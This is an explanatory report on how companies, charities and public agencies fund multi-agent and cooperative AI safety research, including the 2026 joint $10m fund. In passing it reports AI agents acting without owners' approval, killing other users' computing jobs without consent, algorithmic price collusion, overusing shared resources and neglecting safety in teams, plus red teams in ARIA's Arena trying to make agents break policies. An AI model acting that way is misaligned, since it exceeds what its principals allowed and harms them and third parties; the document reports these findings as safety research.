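# Corporate funding and partnerships in multi-agent and cooperative AI research

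## What is multi-agent and cooperative AI research, and how does company money reach it?

Multi-agent AI research studies what happens when several AI systems act in the same setting and affect one another's results. Cooperative AI is the related study of how AI systems can help agents, human or artificial, reach outcomes that are better for all of them. Companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do some of this research with their own staff and support outside research, often alongside charities, public agencies and universities. These companies also build and sell the agents being studied, which gives them a commercial stake in the findings as well as models and computing power that few outsiders have.

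An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. It may search a catalogue, run code, send messages or place an order. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents that affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. If they act for different principals and nobody is in charge of them all, the setting is multi-principal.

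Two experiments illustrate the difference. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a project-manager agent split a programming job into eight parts for eight coder agents. All nine ran on the same model and worked towards the same goal, and one operator could rewrite any agent's instructions. In a market, nobody has that control over every agent. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees an agent each and let the agents haggle over the employees' belongings. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. Even there, one company had made every agent and the owners were colleagues. Agents of rival firms would have less in common, and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates something closer to that case, with consumers' agents on one side and businesses' agents on the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's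 2026 announcement of a joint research fund, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, describes most present-day systems as teams under a single principal, with mixed populations of agents only beginning to appear.

### Two loyal agents and a bad result

Suppose two manufacturers each use a purchasing agent to buy the same scarce component from one supplier. Each agent can order only what its manufacturer needs, or pad the order to secure a reserve. If neither pads, the supplier serves both on time. If only one pads, its manufacturer gets the reserve and the other runs short. If both pad, the supplier rations the stock, and both manufacturers have paid for reservations that bring them nothing.

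*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs below for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of such a trap. Here they can represent gains in hundreds of thousands of dollars, relative to when both pad.

| | B orders what it needs | B pads its order |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders what it needs** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 0.5, B gains 1.5 |
| **A pads its order** | A gains 1.5, B loses 0.5 | A gains 0, B gains 0 |

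If B orders honestly, A earns 1.5 by padding and 1 by ordering honestly. If B pads, A gets 0 by padding and loses 0.5 by ordering honestly. Padding is better for A by 0.5 either way, so an agent loyal to A pads, and an agent loyal to B pads for the same reason. Both principals end with 0 when both could have had 1. Neither agent malfunctioned, and more obedience from either would not have changed the result. This is a mixed-motive situation, in which the parties' interests partly agree (both would rather that everyone order honestly than that everyone pad) and partly conflict.

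Remedies have to change the situation itself. One that Dafoe and colleagues discuss is a conditional commitment, in which A's agent binds itself to order honestly if and only if B's agent does. Another is repetition, in which B's agent might start honestly and then copy whatever A's agent did last. If each round is followed by another with probability *p*, honest ordering throughout is worth 1/(1 − *p*) to A on average, while padding throughout is worth 1.5, all of it from the first round. Honesty is therefore worth more once *p* exceeds one third. But the calculation assumes that each agent can recognise the other and observe what it did, which strangers on the internet often cannot do. This is why the field is interested in agent infrastructure, the shared protocols and services through which agents identify themselves, communicate, make commitments and build reputations.

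Such problems could realistically arise in purchasing. When firms let agents negotiate with suppliers, the agents' offers and concessions directly determine the contract terms, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out. Automation also extends bargaining to supplier relationships too small to be worth a human negotiator's time, so a systematic error can repeat across many contracts. Researchers have also begun to test language-model agents on the textbook games. *CoopEval* (2026) covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas, along with mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation.

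The payoff table shows why cooperation can be hard even for flawless agents, but present-day agents can also fail in ways it does not predict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave four to sixteen researchers an agent each and a shared overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. Low scores were associated with inaction and with using computing time on jobs that never finished. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to sixteen. Episodes in which agents killed or shrank one another's jobs without consent usually scored higher than comparable episodes without this interference.

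### What a test of one model can miss

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three classes. In all three, an agent can look sound when tested alone.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. The report includes an experiment with two driving models, one trained on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of pulling left. When they shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Testing either model alone on its home roads would not have revealed the problem. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, so the results show that such a failure can happen but give little indication of how often it would.

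Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could be changed to make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The padded orders are a small example. A larger one comes from GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. A model might explain overfishing correctly in a one-to-one test and still help to overfish the lake.

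Collusion is unwanted cooperation, especially between sellers, whose customers depend on them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Tested alone, such an algorithm would just look profitable. The evidence for collusion is indirect because it rests on margins. The programs were much simpler than today's agents, and they could raise prices without being designed to collude.

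In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. That is less true now, and newer experiments measure how much is missed by testing an agent alone. In one task from Srinivasan and colleagues, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams scored about 59 percentage points lower on catching cases than those written by a single agent. With the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the models tested. An operator could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the model's solo score or from its record in a different team. The researchers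 attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents kept to their own part of the job and left the safety of the whole to others.

### How the field got its name

Computer scientists had studied multi-agent systems for decades before *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* first proposed cooperative AI as a field in December 2020. The paper was written for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and one of them, Kate Larson, was also at the University of Waterloo. The other, first author Allan Dafoe, was then at the University of Oxford.

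Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had focused too much on games such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a rough keyword count, such games accounted for 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers and about 2% of those in economics papers. They also distinguished the new field from AI alignment, which concerns the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal intends. Cooperative AI concerns a "horizontal" problem between two or more principals whose preferences all count. The two purchasing agents failed at the second problem even though they had solved the first. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that cooperative skills can be used to exclude or coerce outsiders.

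A commentary in *Nature* brought the idea to a wider readership in May 2021. Its central claim, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), was that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. Of the six authors, Yoram Bachrach, Thore Graepel and Larson had co-written the 2020 DeepMind paper, and Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft. Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield held academic posts, though Dafoe later joined DeepMind. Company researchers therefore helped to write the field's founding agenda. The commentary also announced the field's first dedicated charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with an initial philanthropic commitment of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit.

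The overlap has continued. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the foundation published, has 44 authors. Seven listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one listed Anthropic and one listed Meta. According to a note in the report, listing an employer does not imply the employer's endorsement.

### The forms of company support

Company support takes several forms, and they differ mostly in how much the company gets to decide.

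A company has the most control over **in-house research**, where its own staff do the work. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic chose the question, the models, the participants and what to publish. It also ran a hidden comparison, giving some employees an agent based on a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Anthropic could not control whether outsiders would find a pilot among its own volunteers convincing, or what they would find if they repeated it.

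A **sponsored research agreement** is a contract under which a company pays a university for specific work. The company can negotiate the topic, the timetable, rights to inventions and time to read a manuscript before publication, but it cannot fix the result in advance. The university's freedom to publish depends on the contract's terms. The parties seldom make these contracts public, so examples from cooperative AI are hard to find and even harder to judge.

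With a **grant**, the researcher usually proposes the project and the funder chooses among proposals. The two sides then sign an agreement, which may cover matters such as intellectual property and liability. Google DeepMind is a partner in the field's main current example, the joint fund of up to $10 million opened in 2026. The terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, for example, prohibit lobbying. They also cap indirect costs (the share an institution takes for overheads) at 10% for projects that the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences pays for. Funders can set the subject, the budget and the conditions, but they can suppress an unwelcome conclusion only if the agreement gives them that right.

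A **gift** comes with a simple letter and few conditions. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) recommends gifts because they generally involve less administration and reporting than grants. Schmidt Sciences is not a company, but a company's gift to a university laboratory would work the same way. The company would pick the recipient and the amount, then give up most of its say over the work. Schmidt Sciences funds large projects as a series of one-year gifts, and any funder that pays by the year keeps some influence because it can decline to pay for the next one.

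**In-kind support** is computing, software, staff time or access to models, given instead of money. *Aligning AI Teams* looks like an example. Its first author was at Harvard University, two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the team ran its tests on five Anthropic models, one of them a preview release. A company can decide which models to open, to whom and for how long, and researchers without access can't run the experiment. The company does not control the results once the experiment runs, and here they included a large safety gap in the most capable of the five models. This was not an outside audit, however, because Anthropic staff were among the authors.

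In a **contest**, the organisers write the rules, build the environment and choose the measure of success, while the entrants choose their methods. For example, the Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024 used Google DeepMind software to test language-model agents in social dilemmas. A company that supplies the environment has a lot of influence over what counts as cooperation, but it can't control which entry scores best if the scoring is fixed beforehand.

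The remaining forms of funding support individual people. A **fellowship** pays someone to do research for a limited time. Sahan Paliskara and Nattaput Namchittai did their work for *Worse Together* in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Andrew Lampinen of Anthropic as co-author. The company selects the fellows and can steer them towards its own questions and models, but it cannot decide where they work or what they study afterwards.

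A **dual appointment** lasts longer. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Graepel as a distinguished research scientist at Google DeepMind and chair of machine learning at University College London, and Natasha Jaques as an assistant professor at the University of Washington and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. The company can set the projects and publication rules for the time it pays for, but it has no authority over teaching and appointments at the university, or over research done there without company resources. But the same person may pursue one line of work in both places, and readers cannot tell from a paper's affiliations which employer's time, computers or permission it required.

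## Who pays for this research, how much, and why?

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has the largest published budget for research on how AI agents interact, at £49.8 million. The field's own charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), depends almost entirely on one nonprofit donor. Company contributions are harder to determine because the programmes with published totals pool company money with charitable or public money, and companies seldom state the cost of studies by their own staff.

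### A charity with one main donor

The $15 million promised to CAIF in 2021 came from Macroscopic Ventures, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer*, a job advertisement from spring 2026. Older documents credit the Center for Emerging Risk Research or Polaris Ventures, which are earlier names of the same Swiss nonprofit. It began as the Center for Emerging Risk Research in 2019 and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. In September 2021, it also promised Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for a laboratory on the foundations of cooperative AI.

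The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) received £2,368,177 in 2024, all but £8,165 of it from grants, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. The charity reported $3.0 million from Macroscopic for that year, one instalment of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment. At 2024's average exchange rate of about $1.28 to the pound, that is roughly £2.35 million, so Macroscopic seems to have supplied nearly all of CAIF's income. CAIF does not state whether the $11.4 million is part of the original $15 million, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

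The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of CAIF lists no government grants for 2022, 2023 or 2024. In May 2026, the latest year on OpenCharities' public data page, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, was 2024, as the 2025 accounts were not due until autumn. CAIF seems to see the dependence as a weakness, since it advertised for a new chief executive to build "a diversified funding base".

Macroscopic funds cooperative AI as one way to reduce extreme risks from conflict. It also funds work on the misuse of AI and on AI welfare. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million. CAIF's commitment averages $2.85 million a year, which would be about a tenth of that.

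Macroscopic has invested in an AI company. Anthropic named the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and again in its second. If Macroscopic kept its shares, Anthropic's growth has increased the amount it can give in grants. Anthropic has no say over how its shareholders spend their gains, so CAIF's income is not Anthropic's money. But the field's main charitable donor has had a financial interest in the success of an AI company, which is easy to miss when its funding is called a "philanthropic commitment". Other donors have also invested in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, took part in the first round. Jaan Tallinn, who led that round, is a donor to the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme that four AI companies support.

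Most of the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants go to universities. The foundation published details of twelve grants up to December 2024 and added five by July 2025, with four more to come. The seventeen total about $3.7 million, converted roughly into dollars. They range from £10,000, for a project at University College London on agents that steer how their opponents learn, to $500,000 each for Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. A grant of $293,574 to the University of Washington pays for research on how self-interested agents develop cooperative norms, using environments such as GovSim, the simulation in which language models overfished a shared lake.

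Lack of money does not seem to have limited CAIF's grantmaking in 2024. It received a little more than 350 grant applications and funded three, for a total of £657,000, with two more projects still under revision. It spent £636,290 less than it received and ended the year with £2.7 million in reserves, against a minimum target of about £150,000. CAIF responded by describing its scope more precisely and asking only the best applicants for full proposals, which suggests that many applications had been a poor fit. In its first round of PhD fellowships, it judged 30% of 150 applications to be relevant and of high quality. Interest has grown since then, and CAIF's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applicants for 14 places. A larger budget will pay for more research only if enough of those applicants have projects worth funding.

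### Public and philanthropic money

ARIA's programme is of a different size. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes tools that would let agents deal securely with strangers' agents while respecting their own users' preferences. An agent would first turn its user's loose wishes into a security policy limiting what it may reveal or agree to. It would then negotiate a shared policy with the other agents, choose or build a protocol to enforce it (often with cryptography), and report back on what happened. In the purchasing example, a manufacturer's agent might prove that the firm could pay for an order without revealing how much cash it had.

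The programme includes a contest called the Arena, open to teams worldwide, with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents receive a task and a security policy, meet other teams' agents, and are scored separately on finishing the task and following the policy. Red teams enter only to make other agents break their policies. ARIA planned to divide £250,000 a quarter among the active challenges and to award a £1 million grand prize each season.

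ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects and two theory teams as the first awards. They include a centre for cryptographic trust co-led from the University of Cambridge, a security project at the University of Edinburgh and a manufacturing-data project at the company Matta. ARIA lists no sums for individual projects, but its call offered £200,000 to £2 million for each tooling project, and £100,000 to £3 million across the two tracks. If the awards stayed within those ranges, the nine together cost between £1.6 million and £20 million, less than half of the budget. ARIA has since taken proposals in quarterly batches, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a cutoff of 31 October 2026.

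Counting the full £49.8 million as cooperative AI research would be generous, because much of it pays for security engineering, including a project that embeds watermarks in robots' movements. ARIA also wants companies to adopt the tools and hopes that market demand will lead to further improvements after the programme ends. Still, every track supports interactions between agents whose users have no particular reason to trust one another, which is the multi-principal problem.

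Schmidt Sciences mostly funds AI safety in general. Its AI Safety Science programme started in 2025 with $10 million, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new $10M AI Safety Science program*. The programme selected 27 projects, which works out at about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences also arranged in-kind support, with computing from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and model access from OpenAI.

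Multi-agent work is a small part of this portfolio. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 27 projects on understanding safety, and five of them have "multi-agent" or "multiagent" in the title. One of the five, on building test environments, may use several agents as a tool without studying how they interact. A second list has 20 projects on models that do extra reasoning before they answer, and none of them has either word in its title. Five awards of average size would total about $1.9 million. Titles are a crude guide, though, and a project on "long-term safety behavior of agents" might also involve several agents.

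Schmidt Sciences' general safety call for 2026 also covers multi-agent risks, under one of its three aims. The grants directory Granted AI lists awards of up to $1 million for focused projects and from $1 million to more than $5 million for larger ones. The call has no separate budget for multi-agent work, so how much it gives to that work will be clear only from the projects it selects.

### What companies pay outsiders

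The AI Safety Fund is the main joint grant programme of the large AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several charitable donors in October 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million. The Forum, the four companies' industry body, has run the fund since the first administrator closed.

In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million between them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes two clearly multi-agent projects. The Institute for Decentralized AI is studying the oversight of agent networks, and the University of Toronto is studying whether agents regulate one another's behavior through sanctions. The Forum doesn't give sums for individual projects. If both received the average grant, their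 combined funding would be about $0.9 million, some of it from charities.

The joint fund that opened in June 2026 is much more narrowly targeted, with all of its money, up to $10 million, set aside for multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, CAIF and ARIA are partners, with support from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, but they have not published how much each pays. ARIA's share could come from the £49.8 million it had already announced, and CAIF's from money that Macroscopic had already promised.

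OpenAI ran an earlier programme on its own, offering grants of $10,000 to $100,000 in December 2023 for research on the effects of AI agents and ways to make them safe. Few companies sold agents at the time, and the programme is now of historical interest. Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Chinese companies such as Tencent also support outside AI researchers, but it is hard to tell from published figures how much of that support, if any, goes to multi-agent safety.

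| Funder | Kind of body | Amount | Years | Purpose | Share for multi-agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic Ventures, to CAIF | Nonprofit | $15m commitment; $11.4m over four years, possibly overlapping | From 2021 | CAIF's grants, events and staff | All |
| Macroscopic Ventures, to Carnegie Mellon | Nonprofit | $3m | From 2021 | A cooperative AI laboratory | All |
| CAIF | Charity | About $3.7m in 17 published grants | 2021 to July 2025 | Mostly university research | All, but largely Macroscopic's money passed on |
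| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Public agency | £49.8m | From 2026 | Secure dealings between different users' agents | All, broadly defined |
| Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, CAIF and ARIA, with Google.org | Company, charities and public agency | Up to $10m; no split published | From 2026 | Safety of agents with different principals | All |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | Philanthropic organisation | $10m | From 2025 | General AI safety | 5 of 27 projects, by title |
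| AI Safety Fund | Four companies and charitable donors | More than $10m; no split published | From 2023 | General AI safety | 2 of the latest 11 grants, by title |
| OpenAI agent grants | Company | $10,000 to $100,000 each | 2023 | Effects and safety of agents | Not separated |

The amounts in the table overlap, so they do not add up to a total for the field. Companies contributed at most about $11 million to the 2026 fund and the AI Safety Fund's two multi-agent grants, or roughly a sixth of ARIA's budget. This assumes that Google paid for the whole of the 2026 fund and that companies paid for both grants. The true figure is probably lower, since both programmes have other donors. It excludes in-house research, which may well cost more once salaries and computing are included. No cost is public for in-house experiments such as *Project Deal*, in which Anthropic's agents traded employees'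 belongings.

### Why a useful study can go unfunded

A published safety study is close to what economists call a public good, which many people can use at once and its producer cannot easily keep from anyone. If one lab pays to study how agents from rival companies behave in a shared market, the other labs can read the result for free.

Suppose the study costs 10, in units of $100,000, and its results are worth 4 to each of five labs. The total benefit is 20, twice the cost. But a lab that pays alone spends 10 to gain 4 and ends up 6 worse off. If all five split the bill, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. The results change with the number of labs that share the cost:

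| Labs that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each lab that does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | none left out |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |

If one lab withdraws from the group of five and the other four keep paying, its gain rises from 2 to 4. A second lab could then withdraw and raise its gain from 1.5 to 4. But each of the remaining three does better to stay in and gain 0.67. If one of them withdrew, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would cancel the study and everyone would get nothing.

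A lab's best choice here depends on how many others will pay, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where padding an order was the better choice whatever the other side did. In a stable result, either three labs pay and two benefit for free, or nobody pays because no lab will go first. The labs can get stuck with nobody paying, even though they would all prefer that three labs paid. They can also lose a lot of time arguing over which two benefit for free.

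A joint fund can break the deadlock by making each contribution conditional on the others. If each of the five labs agrees to pay 2 on condition that the others do too, a lab that withdraws gets 0 instead of 4, so paying becomes the better choice. A charity or public agency could also break the deadlock by covering part of the cost. If it covered half, two labs could pay the remaining 5 at 2.5 each and still gain 1.5 each. If it covered more than 6, a single lab would gain by paying the rest.

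Some funders also argue that markets will leave some of this research undone. Schmidt Sciences calls advances in the science of trustworthy AI a "global public good". It thinks commercial incentives are often weaker for basic safety research than for capabilities and products, especially when the benefits are widely spread or slow to arrive. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems and others to "fall through the gaps", which the 2026 fund is meant to fill. The call for proposals, published on Schmidt Sciences' site, therefore excludes commercial product development and invites work that "markets would not otherwise do".

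The arithmetic treats the five labs as equal and assumes they know in advance what a study is worth. In practice, a company with a large share of the agent market might value a study at more than 10 and pay for all of it. A study might also reveal something embarrassing about one lab's agents, which would give the study negative value for that lab and high value for everyone else. A fund in which every contributor had a veto would be a poor way to pay for such a study.

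### Whether companies neglected the subject

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by research area 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Multi-agent safety was one of three areas that had few or no papers and where they did not expect the companies' incentives to become much stronger. They warned that progress there might be slow without governments, charities or academics.

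Publications are an imperfect measure because companies keep some research to themselves, so Delaney and colleagues considered incentives separately. Their finding still fits the public-good account. If a failure arises between two companies' agents, neither company bears all of the harm or receives all of the benefit of preventing it.

Their forecast about incentives now looks too pessimistic for at least two of the three companies. Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, and its staff and fellows worked on the 2026 experiments with teams of coding agents and with agents sharing a computing budget. Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety*, on the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from networks of specialised systems rather than a single agent, and then became a partner in the joint fund. But the labs publish more of everything than they did in 2024, so multi-agent safety could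 have grown in absolute terms and still be a small share of their safety research. Repeating the 2024 survey would show whether that share has grown.

Between the survey and the joint fund, companies began to sell agents in earnest. Once a company has customers for its agents, it can benefit from multi-agent research in ways its rivals do not. In the arithmetic above, a lab would pay for the whole study if these private benefits exceeded 6.

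### What a company can gain for itself

The most direct private benefit to a company funding this research is a safer market for its own agents. A business will hesitate to let an agent buy components if other agents can easily cheat it, and the company selling that agent then loses the sale. Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organisations to communicate, negotiate and trade, and asks whether sudden shifts in their collective behaviour could set off unpredictable economic activity or new security problems (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). It writes that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone". Labs also have a practical reason to work together, because a lab that tests only its own models learns little about how they will interact with a competitor's.

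Companies have reason to describe their motives attractively, so the research they choose to fund is better evidence of those motives than their announcements. The funders want researchers to test and strengthen protocols that agents already use, such as A2A. Google launched A2A in 2025 and stands to gain if outside researchers find the protocol's weaknesses before attackers do. But Google did not write the call alone, and the funders give a reason that does not depend on its interests. They say that existing protocols tend to put usefulness ahead of security, and that a safer replacement is unlikely to be adopted once many people rely on them.

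The same lock-in gives companies a reason to care about standards. A company that helps shape a shared protocol early can avoid rebuilding its products around someone else's later. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation to look after shared infrastructure for agents. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that 97 companies joined at the first opportunity, within three months of the foundation's formation. Nalley chairs the foundation's governing board and works for Amazon Web Services. The number of new members is good evidence that companies want to be present where others settle the technical rules, but membership of a standards body is not research funding. A university grant is a much less certain way to shape a standard, since the researcher may conclude that the funder's preferred protocol is unsafe.

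There is weaker evidence that companies fund this research to influence regulation. In 2024 CAIF took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it reports that later drafts adopted most of its additions on multi-agent risks. A funder of the field might hope for similar access to the people who write the rules. But CAIF's money that year came almost entirely from Macroscopic, and its additions gave AI companies more risks to consider, which is not the usual aim of industry lobbying. A company could still benefit if new rules matched safeguards it already had and were expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

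Hiring is a more plausible motive. Few researchers specialise in multi-agent safety, and companies compete with universities for them. Company fellowships let employers work with people before offering them jobs. Contests can serve a similar purpose. CAIF's main aim for the 2024 Concordia contest, which ran on Google DeepMind software, was to build a community of researchers working on cooperation between language models. The contest drew 197 participants and 878 submissions, giving many people experience with the company's tools. CAIF's summer school that year had 46 attendees, and 74% reported that it had strengthened their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. These programmes enlarge the pool companies can recruit from, though a company may still lose the people it trains to a rival. Evidence is missing on how many fellows, grantees and contest entrants later joined the companies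 that supported them.

Reputation is the hardest motive to test, since a company seeking only publicity could make the same donation as one seeking only good research. Publicity is perhaps most likely to be a motive when the support is in kind. When OpenAI gave Schmidt Sciences' grantees access to its models, both Schmidt Sciences and Carnegie Mellon mentioned it in their announcements. Model access usually costs the provider less than its list price, so a company can earn that credit quite cheaply. The access may be worth the full price or more to researchers, since some experiments are impossible without it.

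## How does the $10 million fund of 2026 work?

The fund offers universities and nonprofits up to $1 million each to study the safety of agents that act for different principals. Google DeepMind and four other organizations announced it on 11 June 2026, with a total budget of up to $10 million.

| Body | What it is | Published role |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropic organisation | Partner; manages the call's operations |
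| Google DeepMind | AI company's research laboratory | Partner; its paper *Distributional AGI Safety* helped inspire the call |
| Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) | Charity | Partner; its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* helped inspire the call |
| ARIA | UK public research funder | Partner; the thesis behind its Scaling Trust programme helped inspire the call |
| Google.org | Google's charitable arm | "Supports" the fund |

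Schmidt Sciences has the clearest role, which includes answering applicants' questions and supplying the FAQ. Google.org's support is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes Google.org as a provider of funding, programmes and technical expertise to nonprofits, so its support probably includes money but could also include staff time or computing.

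### Preparing a proposal

In an invented example, a university team wants to know whether purchasing agents from rival AI companies start padding their orders when a component runs short. The team plans to build a simulated market, hire a postdoctoral researcher and ask for $1 million over two years.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's copy of the call, Tier 1 offers up to $300,000 for pilot studies, exploratory projects and focused technical questions. Tier 2 offers $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative work. Projects in either tier last one to two years, and a team may apply to both.

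The purchasing team is asking for the Tier 2 maximum of $1 million. The fund could pay for ten awards of that size, or 33 at the Tier 1 maximum of $300,000. Tier 1 has no minimum, so smaller awards could push the number higher. The partners have not published a split between the tiers, but five awards of $1 million and 16 of $300,000, for example, would use $9.8 million. The largest awards would be big for this field. None of the 17 grants that CAIF had published by July 2025 exceeded $500,000.

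Applications closed at 11:59 pm on 8 August 2026 "anywhere on Earth", meaning when that date ended in the last time zone. CAIF's launch announcement gave the date as 9 August, so anyone who relied on it risked missing the deadline by a day. Applicants had 58 days from the launch, with online briefings on 30 June and 23 July.

Many teams had less time than that, because a university's research office normally checks a proposal before it goes out. The University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a notice to its researchers, required all material in final form five business days before the deadline, around 3 August. Albany described the application as a single step. If so, every team had to write a full proposal before learning whether the funders liked the idea. CAIF had moved away from that approach in its own grantmaking after receiving a large number of applications in 2024.

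Applicants could use AI to draft their proposals, though the lead researcher remained responsible for accuracy. The funders did not accept letters of support. The call's FAQ allowed more than one proposal from the same researcher without giving a limit, but Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*, which set out its standing rules, allow at most two new proposals per call from the same lead researcher in a calendar year.

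### Why companies can join but not lead

The money has to go to an educational, scientific or other charitable organisation. Universities, national laboratories and nonprofit institutes anywhere in the world may lead a project. Independent researchers may also apply, but they must find a nonprofit to manage the award before the funding becomes final.

Schmidt Sciences must establish that a recipient institution outside the United States is eligible for charitable funding under US law. It usually pays a specialist service, NGOSource, to determine whether the institution is equivalent to a US charity. A new determination can take up to 90 days, so a foreign university that learned of an award in November might not receive money until February. US tax rules also make it awkward for foreign recipients to spend the money on activities in the United States, and Schmidt Sciences suggests that they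 pay for most American conference trips from other sources.

A company may join a university or nonprofit as a partner, as long as the project serves the programme's charitable objectives. The purchasing team, for example, needs agents from several companies, and perhaps records of how those agents behave with real customers, which a university cannot produce by itself. Because a nonprofit leads the project, the institution answerable for the money has no product to sell.

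Other funders in the field are less strict. ARIA's own Scaling Trust programme includes a project led from the manufacturing-AI company Matta, and the Frontier Model Forum lists Nemesys Insights LLC among the AI Safety Fund's grantees. The joint fund's ban on company leaders therefore probably comes from the charitable status of its money, or from Schmidt Sciences' habits, more than from a general view that companies do poor safety research.

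The rule's practical effect on companies is uncertain. The lead institution normally receives the whole award and passes shares to its partners, who may pass money on again. Schmidt Sciences asks for only the total of each such payment in the budget. The published terms do not make clear whether a company partner may receive some of this money. They also do not exclude the funders as partners, so Google DeepMind could apparently be the industrial partner on a project it helped select.

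### The eight criteria

The funders judge proposals "holistically" against eight criteria, with no published weights or pass mark. Six are common for research grants: fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and a reasonable budget. The other two are philanthropic fit and any additional considerations specific to the funding body.

The criterion of philanthropic fit is whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. If the purchasing team proposed to build an agent that gets manufacturers better prices, the proposal would do badly because manufacturers would pay for that. A study of padding between rival companies' agents should do much better, since each company might leave the others to pay for such a public good.

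Work with commercial value can still meet the criterion. Schmidt Sciences and its partners ban commercial product development, but they welcome open tools and basic research that later finds other uses. Work that benefits one of the funders can also qualify. For example, a study that exposed weaknesses in Google's A2A protocol could meet the criterion, as long as Google was unlikely to have done the work anyway.

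That last condition is hard to judge because it requires predicting what companies will do over the next two years. The forecast that Delaney, Guest and Williams made in 2024 about companies' incentives to study multi-agent safety soon looked too pessimistic. The condition is also somewhat in tension with potential impact, because the closer a problem is to causing trouble in real markets, the more useful a solution would be and the more likely a company is to pay for one.

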